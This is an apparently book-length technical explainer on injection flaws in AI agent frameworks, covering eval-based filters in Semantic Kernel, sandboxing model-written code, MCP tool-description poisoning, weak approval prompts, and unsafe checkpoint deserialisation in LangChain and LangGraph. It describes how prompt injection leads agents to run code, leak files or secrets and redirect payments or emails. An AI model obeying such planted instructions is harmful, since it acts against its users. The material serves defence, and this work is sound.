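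The mistake was in the first step, where Semantic Kernel's default filter put the city between quotation marks in a string of Python code, producing `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passed the result to eval. This lambda, a short function without a name, takes a record, x, and checks whether its city is Paris.

An apostrophe breaks this filter, just as it broke the invoice agent's lookup. A search for hotels in L'Aquila would fail, as would a lookup for a supplier called O'Brien. A tester could have found the fault by trying one such name, without knowing anything about security.

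Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that a filter might contain hostile code. The software parsed each filter into a syntax tree, checked that it was a lambda, searched it for names on a blocklist, and then ran it with Python's built-in functions removed. The blocklist was incomplete, and Microsoft's researchers used a prompt to start a program on the computer that hosted the agent.

An attacker might not need the model. Microsoft's security advisory for CVE-2026-26030 (2026) describes an application that lets users submit filter strings directly, for example as search options. The same eval call would then run a user's text without any prompt injection.

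### The four-part repair

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw. Microsoft describes four checks on the filter's syntax tree:

- The filter may contain only approved kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, "and" and "or", arithmetic, and literal values.
- It may call only approved functions.
- It may not use attributes that lead from an ordinary value into Python's internal class structure.
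- The only name it may use on its own is the lambda's parameter, x.

The Paris filter passes because it only compares one field of x with a literal string. A filter that refers to Python's `os` module fails the fourth check, even if nobody has banned that module by name.

The third check is still a blocklist, so it misses anything dangerous that its developers forgot to list or that a later version of Python adds under a new name. The other three are allowlists, so their developers only have to understand the few constructs they approve. If they forget to approve one that is needed, a legitimate search fails. They can still make a serious mistake by approving a function that does more than they realise.

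The four checks limit what a filter can do, but they don't keep the value separate from the filter's structure. The apostrophe in O'Brien would still break the expression. An attacker could also use the value to add a condition made entirely of approved syntax, which could not start a program but could change which records the search returns. This would still be injection by Su and Wassermann's definition, although the attacker would be limited to a much smaller language.

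A later version of Microsoft's source code handles this by passing each value through Python's `repr` function, which writes text as a correctly quoted literal. For O'Brien it uses double quotation marks, giving `lambda x: x.name == "O'Brien"`, and the search works. This form of escaping is more reliable than the one in Su and Wassermann's shop example because the value always goes in the same place, as one side of a comparison. The software still builds the filter as text and then parses it.

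The fix took more than one attempt. Notes for version 1.39.2, republished by NewReleases, mention a change that "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which probably means the filter went from blocking banned syntax to allowing only approved syntax. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links version 1.39.4 to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names, which is only one of Microsoft's four checks. Semantic Kernel's commit list (2026) shows another refinement to the filter on 12 March, about three weeks after GitLab's advisory.

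### Filters that Python never parses

A filter doesn't need to be an expression. The model can supply a field, an operator and a value as three separate arguments, and ordinary code can carry out the comparison:

```python
OPERATORS = {"equals": operator.eq, "at least": operator.ge}

def matches(record, field, op, value):
    return OPERATORS[op](record[field], value)
```

For O'Brien, the field is `name` and the operator is `equals`, so the function compares two pieces of text and treats the apostrophe as an ordinary character. If the model outputs an operator the programmer has not listed, the lookup fails. The programmer should also list the fields a search may use, so that a request for hotels cannot filter on a private column. AppSec Adventures' *Hardening LLM-based Applications* (2025) summarises advice from NVIDIA's red team to replace eval and exec with "safe mappings" of this general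 kind.

Semantic Kernel used to have a similar interface. In *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade*, van Valkenburg (2025), a Semantic Kernel engineer, shows the older style, `equal_to("category", "AI")`. Version 1.34 replaced this with lambda expressions in June 2025. Van Valkenburg describes the new filters as type-safe and easier to read, and notes that code editors can check them as the developer types. They also made it simpler to combine conditions, such as a category, a minimum score and a tag.

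Those advantages apply when a programmer writes the lambda in the source code. The search tool, however, had to create its filter at run time, after the model had chosen a value, and it did so by assembling text. Semantic Kernel's search options accept either a function or an ordinary string as a filter, so a Python type checker would not have flagged the mistake. It would have done so before the program ran if the tool had used Google's query function, which does not accept ordinary strings.

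The code could have kept the lambda without evaluating any text. If a programmer writes `lambda x: x.name == value` in the source code, Python first compiles the comparison with `value` as a variable and later reads the supplier's name from it, the same order as in a parameterised query.

Complicated searches don't require eval either. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, represents a filter as objects. In an example from Tzolov's *Class Filter*, one condition consists of the operator "greater than or equal", the key "year" and the value 2020. A program can join such conditions into larger ones without writing an expression for a parser to read. Spring AI also offers a parser for filters written as text. If a developer pastes a value from a model into that text, the value could alter the filter, although the damage should stay within what the filter language can express. Similar care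 is needed if the framework later translates the objects into a database's own query language.

### Four other frameworks

Flowise, a tool for assembling language-model applications, had a flaw in an agent that answers questions about spreadsheet files. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that the agent had a model write Python, checked the code against a blocklist and ran it without a proper sandbox. Without logging in, an attacker could get code past the check and run it with the Flowise service's permissions. Flowise fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-70477, in version 3.1.3.

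*30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026), a brief news roundup, describes two more cases from July. PraisonAI ran Python written by a model without checking the code's syntax tree or enforcing a sandbox. Langroid evaluated expressions with Python's built-in functions still available, including some that can lead to operating-system commands. If Langroid needs only a limited set of calculations, it can allow only a small part of Python's syntax, as Semantic Kernel now does, but an agent that must run whole programs needs a sandbox.

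Langflow stores sequences of steps called flows, and CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run another user's flow without having to mislead a model. Callahan reports that the security company Sysdig saw attackers using the flaw from 25 June, together with a separate code-execution flaw, to collect passwords for cloud services and keys for language models. The server needed to check who owned each flow, and separating data from instructions would not have replaced that check.

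### Agents that are supposed to run code

The supplier lookup's programmer can remove the eval call without losing any functionality, but a coding agent has to run code. If the bookkeeper asks for a chart of March spending and the model writes a program to draw it, the framework has to treat that program as an instruction. Software can still keep the supplier names in the table as data, but type separation can't do the same for a program that has to run.

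Developers have tried restricting the program's text instead. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), an engineer's blog post, describes a proposal to reject programs that import other code or call exec or eval, and to limit how long programs run. The engineer considers this a useful extra layer that does not fully close the vulnerability. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) later recorded a way around LangChain's restrictions in PALChain, a component that has a model write programs to solve problems. Tightening such rules also makes the agent less useful, because ordinary programs need libraries, loops and files.

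The stronger approach is to let the program run without restrictions inside a sandbox and control everything that crosses the boundary. The same post describes such a design for PyPy, an alternative version of Python. A trusted outer program runs the untrusted code in a separate process, where the code can calculate but can't open a file or make a network connection itself. Each attempt becomes a message to the outer program, which can allow it, refuse it or return something else. The outer program also limits memory and processor time.

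Suppose a sentence in one of O'Brien's invoices leads the model to add a few lines to the chart program that look for the company's banking password. The outer program supplies the March spending table because the task requires it, but refuses the request for the password. It doesn't need to determine why the model wrote those lines.

The sandbox also has to return results in a form the rest of the agent can use safely, such as an image for a chart or a number for a total. If the framework obtained that number by passing the program's text output to eval, it would run untrusted code outside the sandbox.

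Isolation can fail because of the system around it. The 2023 post mentions WebAssembly as one possible way to confine model-written code. Flowise used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in WebAssembly, but this was evidently not enough, since code in the Flowise agent could still act with the service's permissions. Semantic Kernel's own Python tool runs code in isolated cloud containers with separate file systems, but a flaw in the file-transfer functions opened a route to the host computer.

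Even a perfect sandbox can't ensure that a program correctly uses the data and access it is given. A program with access to the March table could miscalculate O'Brien's total or, if it can use the network, send every supplier's prices to an outsider. The company can prevent the leak by denying network access for a task that only draws a chart, but it still has to check the total before paying anyone.

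The 2023 post calls sandboxing difficult to get right and advises developers to avoid these features in production until someone has built and audited a robust sandbox. That advice is now too broad for coding agents, which are mainly meant to run programs, but it is still good for a search box or a calculator, where developers can remove the interpreter.

### How often attackers exploit these flaws

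The advisories show that developers of several frameworks independently made the same mistake, and usually show how they fixed it. They contain much less information about how often attackers exploited it.

Severity scores don't show whether attackers have used a flaw. The maths chain scored 9.8 out of 10, and the Semantic Kernel filter and the Langflow access flaw each scored 9.9. An entry that CISA added to the maths chain's record in February 2025, nearly two years after publication, lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft's March 2026 advisory marked the Semantic Kernel flaw as not exploited and rated exploitation unlikely. Attackers have used the Langflow flaw. The scores measure how easily someone could exploit a vulnerable system and how much damage would follow, not how many vulnerable systems exist.

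An agent built with Semantic Kernel was exposed to the prompt-injection attack only if it combined the search tool with the in-memory store and the default filter. Microsoft's documentation describes that store as useful for prototypes and fast in-memory searches, and its advisory suggested avoiding the store in production as a workaround. The number of exposed agents may therefore have been small, even though Semantic Kernel had more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. Neither the advisory nor the account by Microsoft's researchers gives a count.

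A lack of reported exploitation is weak evidence that none occurred. Microsoft advises operators to check the period when their agent was vulnerable for signs of an attack, such as unexpected programs or outbound connections started by the agent's process. An operator who did not log this activity would have little chance of discovering an old attack.

Counting CVEs does not show how widespread the problem is. LangChain has several for variations on one practice, running model output as code, partly because NVIDIA and others examined it closely. A framework that nobody has studied may have none. If a company made the same mistake in a supplier filter for its own private agent, the flaw would normally not receive a CVE number.

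## Published cases in which tool arguments and descriptions carried authority

Removing eval from a framework does not prevent the misdirected payment, in which the model passes the wrong account as an argument and the tool uses its authority to pay that account. Published flaws show the same problem with files and network addresses.

### What a schema check establishes

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. The agent framework asks the server for a list of them, shows the list to the model and passes on the model's calls. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The invoice agent's payment tool might have this schema:

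```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "account": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["account", "amount"]
}
```

The check would reject a call that omitted the account number or gave the amount as "nine hundred". It would accept either O'Brien's real account number or a fraudster's, because both are strings. Requiring the format of a bank account number wouldn't exclude the fraudster's, which has that format too. A list of permitted accounts would help more, but whether the company should pay can also depend on who asked and whether it has already paid the invoice, and the call includes neither fact.

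The specification requires servers to validate inputs and, separately, to control access. In its example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model supplies in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, the identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. Without that check, anyone who supplies the identifier of another customer's basket can use that basket.

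*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with a web address in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages into a plain-text format. The schema required the address to be a string, and the code checked only that it wasn't empty. The server then fetched the page using its own network access, so a misled model could request internal pages that an outsider could not reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. The developer's patch accepted only ordinary web addresses and rejected private network ones, but a user later pointed out that it was still too weak.

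### A file path that the model could choose

CVE-2026-25592 is a file-transfer flaw in Semantic Kernel that made it possible to escape the framework's Python sandbox. The functions that move files in and out of the sandbox run on the host, the computer where the agent runs. Microsoft says that someone had accidentally marked the .NET version's download function with an attribute that tells the framework to offer the function to the model.

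That one attribute added the function, with a schema for its arguments, to the model's list of tools. One argument was the path where the host should save the file, and nothing restricted it, so a prompt injection could determine where the agent wrote the file. The ability to write anywhere on a computer often gives control of it, because some files determine which programs run. The sandbox confined the code as intended, but the download function could move the code's output outside it.

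The function was safe enough while only the developer's code called it, because the developer chose the path. The attribute made it dangerous by changing who could choose the path. As with Hardy's compiler, this happened without any change to the code that wrote the file. No schema check would have caught it, because a path to a sensitive folder is a valid string.

To fix this, Microsoft removed the attribute, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check for developers who call the function from their own code. The check converts the path to its full form, because a path can start in a permitted folder and then lead back out, and compares the result with an allowlist of directories. For anyone who could not upgrade, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) recommended a filter that inspects each file-transfer call and accepts only allowlisted paths.

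Removing the attribute is the stronger protection because the model can no longer choose the path. With only the allowlist, a misled model could not write outside the permitted directories, but it might still overwrite files inside them, such as last month's spending chart. But with the attribute removed, a developer who wants the agent to save a chart has to write the code that sets where it goes.

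The upload function in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any path on the host, so a prompt injection could lead the agent to copy private files into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar path checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

*CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies it as path traversal, in which a program fails to keep file access within a permitted directory. That label covers the missing path check but not the misplaced attribute that let the model call the function. A developer who relied on the label might validate the path and leave the function available to the model.

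The early NVD entry also named version 1.70.0 as the fix, while Microsoft gives 1.71.0, so a team that followed the first notice may have stayed exposed. OSV rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made it on 9 February, three days after publication, which left little time for anyone to find an attack.

### Command strings and argument lists

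Tools often work by starting another program. If the invoice agent uses a program called pdftotext to extract the text from a PDF, its developer could start it in either of these ways:

```python
subprocess.run("pdftotext " + filename, shell=True)

subprocess.run(["pdftotext", filename])
```

The upper line builds one string and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits the string into words and interprets any special characters. If a file is called `O'Brien.pdf`, the shell treats the apostrophe as an opening quotation mark, finds no closing one, and the command fails. An attacker who could choose the file name could include characters that make the shell run another command.

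The lower line uses an argument list. On Linux and macOS, Python starts pdftotext directly and passes it the file name as a separate item. No shell reads the name, so the apostrophe is an ordinary character. As in a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the structure before the value arrives.

However, pdftotext still interprets the arguments it receives. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some ordinary file utilities have options that delete files or start other programs. Developers can often keep a file name from being read as an option by placing a double hyphen before it, since many programs recognise that as the end of the options. An argument list also doesn't limit which file the model may name. If the agent's account can read the payroll file, pdftotext can open it. And if the program on the list is a shell or a Python interpreter, its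 arguments may be code.

Coding agents often need to combine commands in ways that developers can't list in advance, so many search whole command strings for dangerous patterns and then pass them to a shell. *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (SC Media, 2026) describes a 2026 Adversa AI survey in which these string-matching guards proved inadequate in 10 of 11 agents, because the shell rewrites a command after the guard inspects it.

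### What goes wrong in MCP servers

Command strings are also the most common source of reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In their July 2026 study, Shi and colleagues collected 100 popular servers from GitHub, with 1,856 tools in total. They also searched the US vulnerability database and the servers' GitHub pages for security reports, and found 53 confirmed vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

| Type | Number | What goes wrong |
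|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | Input becomes part of a shell command |
| Path traversal | 9 | Input names a file outside the intended folder |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | The server fails to check the caller's permission |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | A web page reaches a server on the user's own machine or network |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | Input makes the server contact an address it shouldn't |
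| Code injection | 2 | Input runs as program code |
| SQL injection | 2 | Input changes a database query |

Forty of the 53 cases arose when the agent called a tool, and the other 13 arose when the server registered its tools with the agent. In 43 of the 53 cases, outside input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks.

These numbers don't mean that 45% of MCP servers are vulnerable. Thirty-five of the vulnerabilities came from the national database, which covers many more open-source servers than the 100 the researchers collected, and nobody examined every server for flaws.

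Command injection outnumbers SQL injection by more than thirteen to one, even though more of the 1,856 tools access databases (7.1%) than run terminal commands (5.0%). This may be because database libraries now supply parameterised queries by default, while building a shell command from a string is still easy. The comparison is rough, because a tool that appears to do something else may start a shell internally.

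Developers had tried to fix 41 of the flaws. The average fix changed 204 lines of code across three files, though a few large changes could account for much of this. Nineteen fixes replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation and 17 cleaned the input. Four of the 41 flaws remained exploitable afterwards. Fixes took an average of 37 days from the first public report, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended.

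Shi and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a tool's description could protect a vulnerable server without changing its code. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 792 prompts designed to exploit the known flaws, and 56.6% of attempts succeeded. When each description warned of the specific risk, the rate fell to 6.7%. Having the model reconsider each call reduced the rate to 2.2% without the warnings and to 0.04% with them.

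Warnings about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as accurate ones. Attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time with them, compared with 21.6% with a general warning. The model was probably reacting more to how specific the warning sounded than to the rule it gave. The published rates count only successful attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the warnings would block. The experiment shows that a few sentences in a description can greatly change how a model uses a tool, which also makes descriptions useful to an attacker.

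### Descriptions that act as instructions

A tool description is meant as documentation, but the framework puts it in the prompt so the model can decide when and how to use the tool. With MCP, whoever runs the server writes that text. A company that connects its invoice agent to a stranger's currency converter therefore lets the stranger write part of the prompt. Where the service puts descriptions in the system message, the stranger's text also gets more weight than an invoice would.

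Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could abuse tool descriptions, and called the attack tool poisoning. The security company built a tool that appeared only to add two numbers, but hid instructions to the model in its description. When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read private files and sent their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument.

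In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one. The description of a tool on the malicious server changed how the agent used the trusted email tool, and messages went to the attacker even though the user had named a different recipient. The model never had to call the malicious tool. Willison relates such attacks to the confused deputy problem. The invoice agent's check against the account on file would also stop a payment redirected by the currency converter's description.

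Tests that put hostile text only in tool results would miss attacks in tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, points out that poisoned descriptions affect the model before any tool runs. Attacks written for tool results succeeded much less often when the researchers moved them into descriptions, so a model's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

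MCP servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as one marking it read-only. Some frameworks use these annotations to decide whether to ask the user before calling the tool. But a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and advise developers to use network controls or sandboxes when they need a guarantee.

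### How far approval prompts help

The safeguard people usually cite is that a person can refuse a bad tool call. The MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to do so, but does not require it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

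Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer with real files. But people's behaviour in ordinary use is consistent with the results. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they review more carefully when they can see what the agent is trying to do.

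*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, which some users allow to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

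A user can also approve several actions that each look harmless but together do something the user has forbidden. The bookkeeper might let the agent open the file of suppliers' prices and later let it email O'Brien, without realising that the email contains the prices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an interface that shows what the pending action would result in, given what the agent has already done. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions with it than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

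### How far pins and signatures help

Another weakness of approval is that a server can change a tool's description after the user has accepted it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that current clients do not alert users to such changes. The protocol includes a notification for servers to send when their tool list changes, but a malicious server can withhold it.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the framework stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. If the hash later differs, the framework can stop and ask for approval again. This works well against silent changes of wording, but the user still has to read and judge the original description, because pinning doesn't detect one that was already poisoned when the user approved it.

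Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of their descriptions changed within 30 days. At that rate, an agent connected to ten servers would encounter about one change every three months. A person could review that many, so pinning the descriptions would be practical. But Bharti measured the short summaries in the registry, and the longer tool descriptions that reach the model may change more often.

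A tool can also change its behaviour while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports repeatedly sending the same requests to 59 tools from real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses despite pinned server versions. Nothing indicates that any of these changes was malicious. The paper proposes comparing a tool's responses with ones recorded when the user approved it. In a test with substituted tools, this reduced the tasks affected by false results from 15 of 16 to 9. This comparison cannot detect a tool that returns the right answer and secretly sends the user's data elsewhere.

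Signatures can help detect impersonation. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for authenticated tool definitions, points out that MCP had no built-in way to verify who made a tool, so a malicious tool could copy a trusted one's description and claim the same provider. Checking signatures would expose the copy, but a valid signature shows only who published the software, not what it does. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested signed tools that did their advertised job while hidden code leaked data. Signatures and pinning together stopped none of the three variants active in that setup, in three trials of each.

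One of these tools leaked data by adding it to requests that it was allowed to send. It had received all of that data in legitimate calls. To prevent such a leak, a company has to limit the data it gives the tool. A currency converter, for example, could receive just an amount and two currency codes.

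## Published cases in which stored records came back as trusted objects

In several published flaws, an agent framework turned some text from outsiders into live program objects when it read back saved records containing that text. Such records look safe because the company's own software wrote them.

### Why agents save their work

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice agent on a Wednesday to pay O'Brien 6,200 euros. Because the amount is over 5,000 euros, the agent has to wait for approval, and then for Friday. If the server restarts on Thursday, the program loses everything it held in memory. Frameworks therefore save checkpoints, snapshots of an agent's state from which it can resume. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, another of its agent frameworks, lists recovery from failures, planned pauses, audits and moves between machines as reasons to use them. Each checkpoint holds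 the state of every component, undelivered messages, pending requests and shared data. Frameworks also save conversations and cached model replies.

In memory, the pending payment is an object, a value whose class (here, Payment) determines what data it holds and what it can do. Serialisation converts the object into text or bytes so that it can be stored in a file, and deserialisation rebuilds it. JSON has strings, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values), but no built-in way to record that a dictionary used to be a Payment, so many frameworks add an entry that names the class. When the loader finds that entry, it calls the class's constructor, the code that sets up a new object. Besides copying values, some constructors may open a file or contact a server.

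### How a dictionary becomes an object

Imagine a framework that saves a calendar date like this:

```json
{"type": "date", "value": "2026-03-06"}
```

The loader treats the `type` entry as a marker and builds a date object. Now suppose O'Brien sells dried fruit, and the agent records one line of an invoice as an ordinary dictionary:

```json
{"type": "date", "value": "Medjool"}
```

The framework saves this record unchanged. When the framework loads it, it tries to read "Medjool" as a calendar date and fails. An attacker would use the marker for a class more useful to them.

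The repair has to change how the framework saves data, because a more careful loader can't solve the problem. If the fruit dictionary had contained 2026-03-06, its saved text would have been identical to that of a real date object, and no loader could have told them apart. The framework needs load(save(x)) = x for every value x, so `save` must never produce the same text for two different values.

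One repair is escaping. If a dictionary from outside contains the key `type`, the framework wraps it:

```json
{"type": "plain", "value": {"type": "date", "value": "Medjool"}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents without interpreting them. The framework must wrap every outside dictionary that contains the reserved key, including one that already looks like a wrapper. Otherwise, two different values could again be stored as the same text.

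The other fix is to store the marker separately from the data. For example, a database could keep each record's class in its own column that only the framework fills in, much as a parameterised query sends the value separately from the SQL.

### LangChain's reserved key

LangChain marked its own objects with the key `lc`, and its saving functions did not escape that key in other people's data. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Yarden Porat of the security start-up Cyata found it. Cyata (2025) explains that the flaw went unnoticed for two and a half years partly because people looking for this kind of fault examine the loading code, and the missing escaping was in the saving code. Scanners that match code patterns have the same difficulty.

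A prompt injection could influence the extra-information fields in LangChain's model replies, so an attacker didn't need access to the saved records. Some older streaming functions saved and reloaded these replies, and the framework then treated data that resembled its own marker as a trusted object. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), describes this as the most common route of attack and lists a dozen affected uses, including message histories and caches.

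An application that loaded only its own records could therefore still be vulnerable. Neither restricting access to the database nor signing the records would have helped, because the framework itself wrote the hostile dictionary to the database and would have signed it along with everything else.

The loader accepted only approved classes. Cyata found that most of them had harmless constructors, but at least one constructor contacted a server whose address came from the record. LangChain also let a record refer by name to a secret, such as a password or an API key, and by default the loader filled in its value from the application's environment variables. This meant that saved settings didn't have to contain the secret itself. But once outsiders' data could pass for a LangChain object, an outsider could choose which secret to load, and the loader would read it using the application's permission.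 This made the loader a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Cyata found that an attacker could combine the secret lookup with the constructor's server request to send secrets to an outside server.

Sources disagree about whether the flaw also allowed code execution. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* says it did. In Claroty's podcast *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Cyata's co-founder Shahar Tal also describes remote code execution, and says an attacker could create any Python class. Cyata's original report describes only an indirect route, in which the application later fills in a template that the loader has rebuilt, and says Cyata had not confirmed a direct one. The advisory also rules out classes from outside the approved packages. The report and the advisory are more detailed and more reliable than the other two accounts. Red Hat's own score gives the flaw a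 low impact on integrity and none on availability, which would be odd if attackers could run arbitrary code.

### The repair and a second flaw

LangChain released a fix within three weeks of Porat's report. The saving functions now wrap any plain dictionary that contains `lc`, which removes the ambiguity. By default, the loading functions also rebuild fewer classes, no longer read secrets from the environment, and refuse templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code. These defaults limit the damage if a marker still gets through. Most applications needed no changes, but developers who saved their own classes had to list them, and those who relied on secrets from the environment or Jinja2 templates had to turn them back on.

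OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (May 2026) describes CVE-2026-44843, in which a faulty check for secret markers left some dictionaries unescaped, so markers could still get through. Some older functions also still loaded records with the broadest list of permitted classes. An attacker's text could return as a system message and remain in the saved conversation. A sentence from a supplier, for example, could then gain the same priority as the developer's rules without any dangerous constructor. A shorter list of permitted classes may not prevent this, because loading a chat history requires rebuilding messages.

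The maintainers deprecated three of the older functions and tightened the loaders. They consider an application unlikely to be exposed if it first reduces each request to a fixed form, such as a plain string.

### LangGraph's two flaws in combination

LangGraph, a related framework from LangChain's developers, saves an agent's state after each step. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes three flaws in this part of the software:

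| CVE number | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQL injection in the SQLite checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe deserialisation of checkpoints | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Query injection in the Redis checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |

Porat's timeline in one place lists the deserialisation flaw as CVE-2026-28227. This is a misprint, because the rest of the article and the announcement by Check Point, the security company that had since bought Cyata, use CVE-2026-28277.

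An application can let users search an agent's history by details attached to each checkpoint, such as a user's name or a step number. LangGraph's SQLite store safely passed the search value as a parameter but pasted the field name into the query text, so an apostrophe in the field name could change the query.

LangGraph then rebuilt objects from the bytes in whatever rows the query returned. An attacker who altered the query could make it return a row that had never been in the database, and so supply a false checkpoint even if the database account was read-only.

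The false checkpoint was dangerous because the loader was unsafe. LangGraph used MessagePack, a compact binary format, which it extended to store Python objects. A saved object could specify a Python module, an item in that module, and an argument. The loader then called that item, which could be a function that runs operating-system commands.

According to The Hacker News' *LangGraph Flaw Chain Exposes Self-Hosted AI Agents to Remote Code Execution*, the SQL injection scored only 7.3 for severity and the checkpoint loader flaw only 6.8. Severity scores rate each flaw separately, but together these two could give an attacker control of the server. The loader flaw probably scored lower because an attacker would normally need to alter the checkpoint store first, and the SQL injection removed that obstacle.

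The combined attack was possible only if a company self-hosted LangGraph with an affected store and let users control the search filter. LangChain's managed service used a different database and was not vulnerable. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many applications met these conditions.

Porat also found places where LangGraph inserted numeric arguments, such as the maximum number of results, directly into its SQL. The code had integer type hints for them, but Python doesn't enforce type hints at runtime, so these arguments could contain text. LangChain changed the code to pass these values as SQL parameters too.

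LangChain fixed the SQL injection in December 2025, which was enough to break the chain, and released a fix for the loader in March 2026. By default, according to LangChain's reference page *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the loader still rebuilds types that are not on the allowlist and only logs a warning. Miggo's *CVE-2026-28277* describes a strict mode that developers can turn on to block such types. The permissive default keeps old checkpoints working, but upgrading alone doesn't enforce the allowlist.

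### Microsoft Agent Framework

Porat and Tal also found a checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, reports that one user could use prompt injection to plant a hostile record that would run code when another user rewound the session. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the framework's general release and paid a $10,000 bounty. Callahan reports that the flaw received no CVE number, so a company that relies on CVE lists could have missed it. In the Claroty podcast, Tal says that Microsoft reworked the framework's entire serialisation system in response.

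The framework's file and Cosmos DB stores use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. As CocoIndex's *Unpickle Safety* explains, pickle can by default create any Python class, so a crafted record can run code. The stores now accept only basic types, the framework's own types and any types the developer lists. Microsoft made this the default for Cosmos DB in April 2026 and labelled the update a breaking change because applications that saved their own types had to list them.

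Agent Framework also puts reserved markers in ordinary dictionaries. In June 2026 a maintainer, moonbox3 (2026), proposed encoding any user dictionary that contains one of these markers, so that it comes back as user data. The proposal doesn't mention Check Point's finding and may be unrelated, but it addresses the same ambiguity as LangChain's repair. Microsoft separately advises developers to strip pickle markers from untrusted input before loading it. Stripping is cruder because it alters any dictionary that legitimately contains a marker.

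Microsoft describes checkpoint storage as a trust boundary in its documentation and tells developers to restrict who can write to it. A documentation change by chetantoshniwal (2026) adds that the allowlist is "defense-in-depth, not a security boundary". Restricting access prevents direct tampering with the store, but it would not stop the attack Callahan describes, in which the hostile data arrived through a prompt and the framework saved it.

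Porat helped find the flaws in all three frameworks and was looking for unsafe deserialisation, so they are not independent evidence of how common this mistake is. However, other researchers independently found two of the LangGraph flaws.

### Letting the program choose the class

In each of these designs, the saved record helps to decide what the loader builds. A fixed schema leaves that decision to the programmer:

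```python
def load_payment(record):
    return Payment(
        supplier=str(record["supplier"]),
        amount=Decimal(record["amount"]),
        due=date.fromisoformat(record["due"]),
    )
```

This function always builds a Payment. It reads `due` as a date because the programmer coded it to, and it ignores any extra entries in the record. JSON is enough to store the values, and there is no reserved key to collide with O'Brien's fruit.

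| Format | What the record can choose | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle | Any Python class | Little or none |
| Pickle or marked JSON with an allowlist | Any class on the list | List the application's own classes |
| Plain JSON with a fixed schema | No class | Write and maintain loading code for each kind of record |

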